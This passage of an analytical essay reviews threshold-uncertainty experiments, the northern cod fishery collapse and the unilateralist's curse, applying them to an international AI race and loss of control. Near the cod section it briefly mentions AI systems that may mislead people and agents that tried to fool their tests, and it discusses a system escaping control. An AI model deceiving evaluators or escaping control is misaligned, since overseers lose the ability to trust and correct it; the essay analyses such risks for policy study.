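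Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding. When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not, groups with a fixed loss proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. The students said in a questionnaire that they had used their proposals to encourage others to buy chips. Some avoided proposing the full 200 because they thought a lower figure would be more believable.

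However, the groups with an unknown threshold still bought some chips, although theory predicted they would buy none. About a third of the students bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which was the most common choice, and slightly fewer bought none. Many people were willing to take precautions that cost little, even though those could not prevent the loss by themselves.

### How narrow the range must be

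Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation should survive. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax, and the players have agreed to buy Qmax chips, which is enough to be safe. A player who then buys one expensive chip fewer saves its price, cB, and gives up the small return on it, b. That player also raises the chance of the loss, X, by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if the added risk costs at least as much as the chip saves:

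X / (Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b

Cooperation can therefore hold only if the range is no wider than X / (cB − b), which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line. With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a return of €0.05 per chip, the dividing line is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should hold when the range is 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide, and fail when it is 140 to 160, which is 20 chips wide. Even when the range is narrower than the dividing line, buying nothing remains a second equilibrium, so the players still have to trust one another.

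They tested this on 500 students, again in groups of ten. Holding back one expensive chip always saved a player €0.95.

| Possible thresholds | Expected cost of holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
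| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

When the threshold was somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, six groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided it. The average threshold was the same in both games, so the difference came from making the range ten chips wider. The first and last rows of the table match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same sessions and are not an independent replication.

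The dividing line has the same form as in the illustrative model of two states, where a range was narrow enough if its width was no more than a state's potential loss divided by the value it placed on each unit of progress. A greater potential loss therefore makes more uncertainty tolerable. If the students had stood to lose €150, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. On this reasoning, governments that saw loss of control as ruin could hold back even if they knew very little about where the threshold lay. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15 in both studies, so their data do not show whether a greater loss would have this effect.

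### Ten rounds, and unknown odds

Governments can watch what their rivals do and adjust, but the students buying chips could not. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2015), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues spread the payments over ten rounds. They gave 300 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In every round, each student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the rest of the group had paid. If the group's total after ten rounds fell short of the threshold, each member lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

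Some groups knew that the threshold was €120, which they could reach if everyone paid €2 a round. The rest knew only that it lay between €0 and €240. Some of these also knew the odds of each possible threshold, while others faced ambiguity, meaning that they did not know the odds. To keep the odds unknown even to themselves, the experimenters sent one student to another room to spread 50 balls over a blank grid without knowing what they were for, and used the pattern to set the odds.

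| Information about the threshold | Groups that paid at least €120 |
|---|---|
| Known to be €120 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds, highest at €120 | 2 of 10 |
| Known odds, all equal | 2 of 10 |
| Partly unknown odds | 1 of 10 |
| Completely unknown odds | None |

The groups proposed similar targets, close to €120, whatever they knew about the threshold. Only one of the 40 groups with an unknown threshold paid what its members had proposed. Where uncertainty was greatest, the first round had a lasting influence. One group with completely unknown odds paid €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while another paid €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Groups that split the payments unequally tended to pay less in total. In the questionnaire, 31 per cent of students said they had paid less because others were paying little.

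Ambiguity seems the closest match to AI, since researchers cannot agree on the odds that the danger threshold lies at any given level, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), 360 people in groups of four drew on a shared resource that changed for the worse once they crossed a threshold. Groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that also knew a range for it. The groups later learned the exact location, and what they had known before had no lasting effect on whether they avoided crossing it. A vague estimate may therefore do little more to help people cooperate than a warning that a threshold exists.

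The effect of uncertainty may also depend on the stakes. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments by McBride in which not knowing the threshold reduced cooperation when players had little to gain from reaching it, but could increase cooperation when they had a lot to gain. This fits the idea that people are more willing to hold back when they have more to lose.

### Warnings in the middle of the game

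If a wide range prevents cooperation and a narrow one allows it, an early-warning signal that narrows the range might help a group that has begun badly to cooperate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people from an Australian university, using the ten-round game with groups of six. The known threshold was $120, and the unknown one lay anywhere from $0 to $240. Two sets of groups started with the unknown threshold. Before round six, one set unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and the other that it lay between $108 and $132.

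| Information about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wider warning made no significant difference. The narrower warning raised payments in the second half of the game to about the level of groups that knew the threshold. It also appeared to raise the chance of avoiding the loss from 42 to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups of each kind, this could have been luck.

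The 42 per cent is less of a failure than it looks. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group acting purely in its joint interest would have paid about $107, and the groups paid $101. Even so, the loss was more likely than not, and a group could be sure of avoiding it only by paying $240, all the money its members had. In the poker-chip game, by contrast, full safety was worth the price to the group, but the students did not pay it.

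After the narrower warning, a total of $132, or $22 from each player instead of $20, would have removed all risk. Only two groups in ten reached that total. If everyone paid $20, each would keep $20 but have a 50% chance of losing 90% of it, for an expected $11. If everyone paid $22, each would keep $18 for certain. But a player who paid $20 while the others paid $22 could expect $18.50, so even after the narrower warning, players had an incentive to pay slightly less.

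A warning might also reveal that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 750 adults, average age about 40, who were recruited online and put in groups of five. Each person had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 apiece, and paid 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. Some groups faced a low threshold, either 100 tokens or somewhere from 50 to 150. Others faced a high one, either 150 tokens or somewhere from 100 to 200. The rest began with the 50 to 150 range and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

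| Threshold | Groups that paid at least the average threshold |
|---|---|
| 100, known | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 80% |
| 150, known | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

At the high threshold, uncertainty reduced contributions, as it had in earlier experiments. At the low one, groups that did not know the threshold contributed about as much as groups that did, and the gap between 100 and 80 per cent was of borderline statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because their range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier repeated games. A fully cooperating group that did not know the threshold should have contributed about 119 tokens, compared with 100 when the threshold was known, so uncertainty gave players a reason to contribute more as well as a temptation to contribute less. Groups that contributed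 the same amount were still not equally safe, because 100 tokens guaranteed safety when the threshold was known to be 100 but gave only an even chance of it when the threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 150.

Knowing the threshold was also not always enough when it was high. More than a third of the groups that knew they needed 150 tokens, three-quarters of everything they had, did not contribute that many. In the earlier games, groups that knew the threshold had nearly always reached it, but doing so took no more than about half of what each player could contribute.

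The warnings raised payments sharply in the second half, but too late to make groups safer than those that faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start. A group that had paid 50 tokens by halfway could reach 150 only if every member paid the maximum in every remaining round. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that early warnings can at best supplement other ways of getting people to cooperate, such as rewards, penalties and concern for reputation.

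### Paying to locate the threshold

The players in these experiments received their warnings free, but real research into a threshold costs money. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models people who can pay to learn where the threshold lies. All 100 players are simulated. They play in groups of eight and tend to copy whoever earns more. The threshold is the number of group members who must contribute a tenth of their money. A group that falls short risks losing everything it has left.

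When information about the threshold's location cost a tenth as much as a contribution, groups succeeded more often at nearly every level of risk. When it cost as much as a contribution, they did worse than when it was not available. Paying more for the information than a contribution costs is never worthwhile, however bad the catastrophe, because a player can always contribute without knowing the threshold.

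If one member bought the information and shared it with the group, cooperation began at lower levels of risk. But sharing also gave each member a reason to wait for someone else to buy it. When the information spread through a network, fewer people bought it in some versions of the model, though groups still tended to do better. Small errors in relaying it did little harm. False reports that nobody needed to contribute substantially reduced groups' success, especially when they came from the best-connected members, but success recovered once the sources of those reports were gone.

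There is some evidence that real people would pay to learn where the threshold is. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which players could buy an exact, private signal of the threshold. Groups reached the threshold more often when the signal was available, and more often still when players could see who had bought it.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that governments would fund research on the danger threshold only if it cost much less than slowing down, and that each would prefer its rival to fund it. The model assumes that the research would locate the threshold exactly. Research that narrowed the range only a little would resemble the warnings in the experiments that gave a wider range, which had almost no effect.

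### What carries over to states

Most of the players were students, and the sums were small. Players earned an average of €13.08 in Dannenberg and colleagues' game and $20.15, including $10 for turning up, in Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 game. The 2026 experiment used a wider range of adults and did not find them more cooperative when the threshold was known and high. Nobody has tested what people do when the loss would ruin them. Under the dividing-line formula, a greater loss should make restraint easier, so the experiments may understate how carefully governments would behave.

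Rivalry, however, makes cooperation harder. The players could not use the money they saved against one another, whereas a state that moves ahead in AI gains power over the state that waits. If each expensive chip a student kept had also brought an advantage over the others worth another €0.95, the dividing line would have fallen from 15.8 chips to 7.9, and cooperation should have failed even in the range of 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide.

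In the games, payments add up, so careful players can make up for careless ones. Eight students who bought 20 chips each could have met a threshold of 150 even if the other two bought nothing. If the danger to everyone depends on the most capable AI system, one state's caution cannot offset another's recklessness. A state that is behind would then have less reason for restraint than any player had in these games.

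An AI race would have fewer players, though. In the poker-chip game with a known threshold, about 1 per cent of students seriously broke their word. At that rate, a group of ten should have no serious breach about 90 per cent of the time, which matches the 18 groups in 20 that succeeded. The figure would be 98 per cent for two equally reliable states and about 95 per cent for five companies. These figures apply only to a known threshold. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, 82 per cent of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

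The contribution games also differ from AI development in that a group that did nothing suffered the catastrophe or ran a high risk of it. A state that builds nothing more crosses no threshold, which may make restraint feel more natural. The game of Hembach-Stunden and colleagues is closer in this respect because the danger came from taking too much, as in Diekert's model of a shared reservoir. But people do not reliably hold back in such games either. Dannenberg and colleagues cite several experiments in which people took more from a shared resource when they were less sure of its size.

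After each round, players in the ten-round games also saw exactly what everyone had paid. Governments can't see each other's AI projects that clearly, so they would have to rely more on promises, which were a poor guide in these games when the threshold was unknown. In the 2026 experiment, players made pledges at the start and again halfway through, after five rounds of watching one another, and only the second pledges predicted what their groups eventually paid.

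The closest real case is climate change, which inspired the experiments. In 2009, governments agreed that global warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged emissions cuts too small to achieve this. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in their unknown-threshold games, in which students proposed too little, pledged less than that and contributed even less. The similarity is suggestive, but countries would be tempted to leave the cost of cutting emissions to others even if there were no threshold.

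Hurlstone and colleagues, reviewing earlier work by Barrett and Dannenberg, report that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Governments that behaved like the students would therefore take some precautions, mostly those that require little sacrifice. For example, they might test their models and publish the results, but not give up a lead.

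## What do fishery collapses show about approaching an unknown threshold?

Players in the laboratory experiments risked a few euros, whereas fishing nations have approached unknown limits with whole industries at stake, and their scientists recorded what they believed at each step. The best-documented failure is northern cod, a stock off Newfoundland and Labrador in eastern Canada. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues) reports that people fished the stock sustainably for half a millennium before it crashed within a few decades under "a seemingly sophisticated management regime". Canada knew that overfishing could ruin the stock and employed scientists to estimate how much the fleet could safely take, but the fleet still took too much.

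### From the peak to the closure

Fleets caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1968, the most ever. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who assessed the stock for Canada's fisheries department, report in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that foreign ships took about 85 per cent of that. The international commission in charge mainly regulated the mesh size of the nets, believing that the stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. When it introduced quotas in the early 1970s, it set them well above what the fleets were catching. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

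Until 1977 the fishery looked like a race between states, since each fleet gained by taking fish before its rivals did. That year Canada extended its jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles from its coast and cut other countries' share of the catch, which put one government in control of most of the fishing.

Canada's plan for northern cod was cautious. Its scientists used a benchmark called F0.1, the rate of fishing at which a little extra effort adds only a tenth as much to the yield as it would in an unfished stock. This meant catching roughly 18 per cent of the larger fish each year. To let the stock rebuild, the scientists projected catches at 80 per cent of that rate until the spawning fish weighed 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 they thought the stock had reached this target, and they moved to the full rate.

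The scientists' 1987 assessment estimated the weight of fish aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes, which justified a catch of at least 266,000 tonnes in 1988. In autumn 1988 they realised that this estimate was far too high, and they later cut it by about 40 per cent. Early in 1989 they calculated that fishing at F0.1 would mean a catch of only 125,000 tonnes. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, and the fleets caught about 250,000.

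The government chose a 1989 catch of 235,000 tonnes because, by the assessors' new estimate, it would keep the stock the same size over the year. This was in effect the largest catch that, by that estimate, would not shrink the stock. The assessors later estimated that the 1989 fishing rate was high enough to remove about 43 per cent of prime-age cod in a year, more than twice the intended share.

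In July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the northern cod fishery. The stock fell by more than 90 per cent in the early 1990s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024). Roughly 30,000 people lost their work, and many had few alternatives. An auditor found that 83 per cent of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school, according to *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a history by the advocacy group Probe International that blames politics for the collapse.

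Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no sign that the Canadian cod stocks had run short of young fish beforehand, and their method would almost certainly have detected a 20 per cent fall in their numbers. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the collapses to fishing that grew more intense as the stocks shrank.

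However, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) estimates that natural deaths rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, to a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of the older cod in a year. The water had been at its coldest in seven decades, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991. Some of these deaths may have been unreported catches. If most were natural, the safe catch would have fallen below its 1980s level by the early 1990s, while the government was still working from estimates made in better years.

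### Why assessors missed the decline

The assessors judged how many cod there were from research vessel surveys and from the commercial catch rate, which is how much fish trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. The catch rate is a good guide only if boats do not get better at finding fish as the stock shrinks. But between 1989 and 1992, northern cod gathered in dense groups on a small part of the fishing grounds, where trawlers kept making good catches. Fishing gear and navigation equipment had also improved.

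The biologists Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that assessors had wrongly treated catch rates as proportional to the number of fish, and Walters and Maguire repeated the criticism in 1996. They thought catch rates varied with only the 0.4 to 0.5 power of stock size. If so, catch rates would have greatly understated the decline.

| Fish remaining | Catch rate remaining, power of 0.5 | Catch rate remaining, power of 0.4 |
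|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 25% | 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% | 40% |

Murphy and Shelton (1997) rejected this account in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*. They worked for the fisheries department, so they were defending their own institution. They found no such power relationship in the data assessors had used, and objected that Hutchings and Myers had analysed different data. In their view, catch rates followed the stock fairly well until about 1988 and misled assessors mainly after that. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* also concludes that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed relationship contributed significantly to the collapse.

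The surveys always gave lower estimates of the stock than the catch rates did. Baird and colleagues write that assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two because they couldn't justify giving either more weight, but Murphy and Shelton count only four years in which assessors averaged the results. Averaging an accurate measure with one that is too high produces an estimate that is too high, even though the method looks impartial.

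The largest single error came from the surveys. The 1986 survey found far more cod than those of 1984 and 1985, and this high reading, which turned out to be an anomaly, did more than anything else to inflate the 1987 estimate. The assessors believed it because they had reasons to distrust the two low readings. The water had been unusually cold in those years, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish, which the fleets hardly fished.

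Hutchings and Myers also suggested that the assessors' interpretation reflected the government's hopes for a growing stock. Murphy and Shelton called this a "thinly veiled accusation" against the scientists' integrity and said that the record did not support it.

Some of the warnings were unreliable too. A working paper by Winters, presented at an official review in 1986, argued that assessors had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s. His corrected figures showed it shrinking from 1983 to 1985, but later estimates indicate that it grew over those years. Fishers who used traps near the shore were still making large catches almost until the closure. The government could not easily have told which warnings to believe.

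### The limit that moved

Canada classes fish stocks as critical, cautious or healthy. A stock is in the critical zone, and suffering serious harm, when it falls below a size called the limit reference point. From 2010, Fisheries and Oceans Canada set this limit for northern cod at the average total weight of spawning fish in the 1980s. The stock was at 37 per cent of the limit in the 2018 assessment, according to the department's *Stock assessment of northern cod (NAFO divisions 2J3KL) in 2019* (2019).

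In October 2023 scientists extended their model of the stock back to 1954 and redefined the limit as 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. The table gives three estimates of the stock in 2021. Dividing each estimate by its ratio to the limit gives the limit.

| Assessment | Spawning stock in 2021 | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
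| Before the revision | 411,000 tonnes | 0.52 | 790,000 tonnes |
| October 2023 | 368,000 tonnes | 1.16 | 317,000 tonnes |
| March 2024 | 423,000 tonnes | 1.53 | 276,000 tonnes |

The stock left the critical zone because the limit fell by about 60 per cent, while the estimated number of cod hardly changed. The department has said that the old limit was roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one, which is hard to reconcile with a 60 per cent fall.

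The revision had scientific support, since the model now covered three more decades and included surveys of young cod. Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023) quotes the conservation group's fisheries adviser, who attended the review and supported updating models as data improve. But the department warns that its method lowers the limit when natural deaths rise. The stock can therefore appear healthier when conditions get worse for cod, even if the number of fish hasn't increased.

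In 2024 the government ended the moratorium with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. That March, assessors had estimated a 22 per cent chance that the stock was still in the critical zone. They thought it more likely to shrink than grow by 2027, even without fishing. They estimated that the chance of it being in the critical zone by 2027 was 42 per cent if nobody fished and 49 per cent with a total catch of about 20,000 tonnes, including recreational fishing, so most of the risk did not depend on the quota.

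The next assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), was much more favourable. It put the stock at twice the limit and found that the model had tended to underestimate it. The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, when Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) declared the stock healthy for the first time since the moratorium. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) objected that the department had shifted its benchmarks and played down warning signs such as shortages of food and older fish. It estimated that the total catch would exceed 65,000 tonnes. It is too early to tell which view of the stock is right.

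### Do fish stocks have sharp thresholds?

A fish stock has a sharp threshold if its members reproduce less successfully when there are few of them, perhaps because spawners cannot find mates or predators eat a larger share of the young. Biologists call this depensation, or the Allee effect. In a standard model without it, S spawners produce

R = aS / (1 + S/K)

surviving young, where a and K are constants for the stock. Adding depensation gives

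R = aS^δ / (1 + S^δ/K), with δ greater than 1

Suppose a is 4 and K is 1, and the stock stays level when each spawner leaves one survivor. In the standard model, a spawner in a tiny stock leaves almost four, so the stock recovers from any size once fishing stops. If δ is 2, spawners fail to replace themselves when S is below about 0.27, and the stock shrinks to zero even if nobody fishes.

In 1995 Ransom Myers and three co-authors looked for depensation, a drop in reproduction per fish when a population is small, in 128 fish stocks and found significant evidence of it in only three. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* finds that cod could still produce many potential replacements when their numbers were low. The 2023 review also found no clear point below which northern cod reproduction failed.

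Researchers later found more evidence of a threshold in the neighbouring stock off Newfoundland's south coast. Ardis (2026) reported for the radio station VOCM, in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*, that this stock was still deep in the critical zone in November 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) also lists the cod of the northern Gulf of St Lawrence as critical. A threshold would slow recovery, but so could food shortages.

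A fixed catch quota can create a threshold in a fish stock that would otherwise have none. Suppose a stock grows by 25 per cent a year before fishing and the government sets a fixed quota of 235,000 tonnes a year. Growth replaces the catch only if the stock is at least 940,000 tonnes. If assessors believe it is that large when it is really 800,000, it shrinks by 4 per cent in the first year, which a survey could easily miss. The same quota takes a larger share of the stock each year. In the eighth year the stock shrinks by 61 per cent, and in the ninth there are too few fish to fill the quota.

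This example simplifies the biology, but it shows why the 1989 quota was dangerous. A catch chosen to keep the stock exactly level allows for no error in the estimate of the stock's size.

### Stocks that recovered under set rules

Many fisheries avoid this trap with a harvest control rule, which sets in advance the share of the stock the fleet may take and usually lowers that share as the stock approaches its limit. In the example above, the fixed quota took 29 per cent of the 800,000 tonnes in its first year. A fleet that took 29 per cent of the remaining stock every year would still be overfishing, but after eight years about 560,000 tonnes would remain, compared with 106,000 under the fixed quota.

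The rule also needs a margin for error, because the stock estimate may be wrong. If the stock can replace a loss of 25 per cent a year and assessors overestimate it by two-thirds, as they did in 1987, a rule that takes 25 per cent of the estimate removes about 42 per cent of the actual fish. Taking 15 per cent of the estimate would remove 25 per cent of the actual fish, the most the stock can replace. According to the government, the 2026 quota corresponds to a harvest rate of 12 per cent.

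Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, examined the regularly assessed stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their target levels. In regions with little management, fleets fished about three times as hard and stocks were about half as abundant as the assessed ones. Countries that assess their fish also tend to have more money and stronger institutions, so management may not explain the whole difference. Still, many stocks have recovered even though nobody knew exactly where their limits were.

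Canada, however, did have a safety margin, a policy of fishing at 80 per cent of F0.1. The scientists gave it up in 1983 because they believed the stock had recovered, but the margin would have been most useful if they were wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these fisheries studies discusses AI, so applying them to AI development is an inference. The closest parallel is Diekert's model of rivals sharing a natural resource.

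The clearest parallel is that indicators can mislead. Catch rates came from fishing boats, so they could rise because the boats got better at catching fish, even if there were no more fish. Training can likewise make an AI system better at passing tests without making it easier to control. Unlike the cod, an AI system might also be trying to mislead people, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool their tests. A useful and obedient product may reassure a government in the way that full nets reassured Canada.

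A second, independent measure is not enough either. Canada's research surveys provided one, but its scientists found reasons to doubt the low readings and trusted the high one. AI developers who expect a system to be safe could explain away a failed test in the same way, especially if they had changed the test conditions.

Scientists dispute whether pressure on advisers distorted the cod assessments, but the pressure on ministers is easier to see. A quota of 125,000 tonnes would have eliminated jobs immediately, while its benefits would have come years later. Slowing AI development would also bring immediate losses and delayed benefits, with the added risk that a rival gains a lead. Canada faced little of this rivalry after 1977, and the stock still collapsed. This is a reason to doubt some racing advocates' expectation that a country with a safe lead in AI would use it to slow down.

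The government set the 1989 quota as high as the estimate allowed, like the states that race to a known threshold. Scientists had decades of data on northern cod, which the department calls one of the most thoroughly studied stocks in the world, yet a single review lowered its limit by more than half. AI researchers have no comparable record of what happens near the limit of controllability.

The comparison with AI is weakest on recovery. Northern cod increased again after 1995 because some fish survived and the government could stop most of the fishing. After a loss of control over AI, the world might not have three decades to repair the mistake. A policy that is reasonable for cod, such as reopening a fishery and closing it again if the stock declines, could be reckless for AI.

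Fish catches also add up, so governments can negotiate shares of a safe total. If the danger to everyone depended only on the most capable AI system, there would be no total to divide, and a harvest rule for AI would have to limit each developer separately.

Fisheries managers can also learn from one stock's collapse before they deplete the next, because there are many stocks and they differ. But the warning may come too late for stocks that share the same waters and kind of management. Myers and colleagues note that six Canadian cod populations had collapsed by 1993. The leading AI developers use similar methods, so a weakness that let one company's system escape control might already exist in its rivals' systems.

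## What happens when rival states place the threshold at different levels?

In an AI race, each government acts on its own estimate of the danger threshold, unlike in the northern cod fishery after 1977, where one government controlled most of the fishing and the quota depended on one estimate of the stock. If the estimates differ, fear of losing control restrains both states only at capability levels that both consider dangerous. Below those levels, the more optimistic state sees no reason to stop, and the more cautious one gains no safety by stopping alone.

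### The optimist sets the pace

In the illustrative model, two states with g = 0.5 and w = 1 both thought the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The lowest step at which neither would go further was 0.25. Suppose state A keeps the 0 to 1 range, but state B thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. A sees danger from the first step, while B considers everything up to 0.5 safe.

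If both stand at 0.25, A is content to stay there. B is not, because another 0.1 would earn it 0.15 and, by its own estimate, add no risk. A then keeps level with B, and B stops only when a small further advance would cost as much as it gains:

(1.5 − x)(g + w) = 1 + g·x, which gives x = 0.625

A thinks moving to 0.625 carries a 62.5 per cent chance of disaster, while B thinks the chance is 12.5 per cent. A would much rather both had stayed at 0.25, where its expected payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.49 when both are at 0.625. But once B is at 0.625, A faces the same 62.5 per cent risk whether or not it follows. If A stayed at 0.25, it would fall behind and its expected payoff would be only 0.28.

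Holding back helps a little if B can see A commit to it. B would then stop at 0.5, because a state with a lead has more to lose. A would put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, but its expected payoff would be only 0.44 because it had fallen behind, so it still prefers to keep level with B.

The gap between the estimates determines how far both states go.

| Where B thinks the threshold lies | Lowest stable common step | Chance of disaster, by A's estimate | Chance of disaster, by B's estimate |
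|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (same as A) | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.44 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.625 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 0.81 | 81% | 6% |

As B becomes more optimistic, both states go further and B feels safer. This can happen even if neither state is hostile or reckless. B is cautious by its own estimate, and A is making the best of a situation it can't change.

B's optimism matters only if B has the means to act on it. If a shortage of chips kept B from going beyond 0.2, A would stop at about 0.23. Restricting a rival's chips can therefore slow the race when the optimist is behind, but not when the optimist leads.

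### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar problem among people who are not rivals. They imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on the member with the most favourable estimate, even if everyone wants what is best for all.

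In their model, an initiative has a true value that nobody knows, and each agent's estimate of it contains a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so that nobody should go ahead, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 29 per cent with two agents and 58 per cent with five. The risk rises even though no agent is biased, because each additional agent brings another chance of a large error.

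If each racer's estimate of the danger threshold is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.25, the higher of two estimates will be too high by about 0.14 on average, and the highest of five by about 0.29. A race among five companies is therefore more dangerous in this respect than a race between two governments, even if the companies are just as careful.

An AI race is also worse than the curse in one way, because state A follows B for fear of falling behind, whereas the nineteen cautious nations have no reason to start spraying once the twentieth has. Fear of a rival can also prompt the first step. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British project.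 He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Rational agents can reduce the problem without talking to one another. An agent's decision matters only when everybody else has decided against acting, which is a sign that its own estimate is too high. If the agents also know that initiatives are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only when its estimate is above 0.54, instead of above 0. With four agents, the estimate should be above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to their paper, goes further and attributes the curse to agents who forget that they may be wrong, not to collective action in general.

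For state B, this would mean giving some weight to A's fears. If B split the difference and placed the threshold between 0.25 and 1.25, the common step would fall from 0.625 to 0.44. But B must first believe that A is sincere. A state that is behind benefits from a slower race whatever it thinks about the threshold, so its warnings are weak evidence of what it believes. Bostrom and colleagues also find that a majority vote among those able to act would work well, but two states that disagree cannot form a majority.

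*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against the consensus have mostly benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from mavericks, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. They also note that the curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, which weakens the objection for AI. A permanent loss of control would leave no opportunity to learn from the mistake.

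### Why sabotage looks like a bid for advantage

Since A cannot protect itself by holding back, it has a reason to hold B back. If A could keep B at 0.25 by force or threats, A would stay at 0.25 too, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.49 to 0.84. For that gain, A would accept up to a 42 per cent chance of starting a war as ruinous as losing control of AI. The fear behind shared-fate deterrence can therefore lead to deterrence by sabotage when only one side has it.

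B would see the same act very differently, because it thinks there is no danger at 0.25. If A shared B's beliefs, it would disable B's project and then advance to 0.5, where it would have a lead at no risk. B's payoff would then be 0.875 instead of the 1.15 it expected from the race. To B, the obvious explanation is therefore that A wants to win. A would in fact stay at 0.25 because it thinks going further is dangerous, but B cannot observe A's beliefs.

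A limit of 0.25 that bound both states would reduce B's expected payoff only slightly, from 1.15 to 1.125. B's main worry is that A would hold B to the limit and then exceed it. B would therefore learn more about A's motives from an offer to accept the same limit under inspection than from any description of the danger.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a reversed version of the curse, in which any member of a group can spoil an initiative that needs everyone's consent, so the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome. If every state can both build dangerous AI and sabotage the projects of others, the most optimistic state determines how far development goes and the most pessimistic one determines when attacks begin. Bostrom and colleagues mention a possible "costly tug-o-war between disagreeing agents". In their model, a group of five would be as likely to sabotage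 a project with a true value of +1 as to launch one with a true value of −1.

### What Beijing has said

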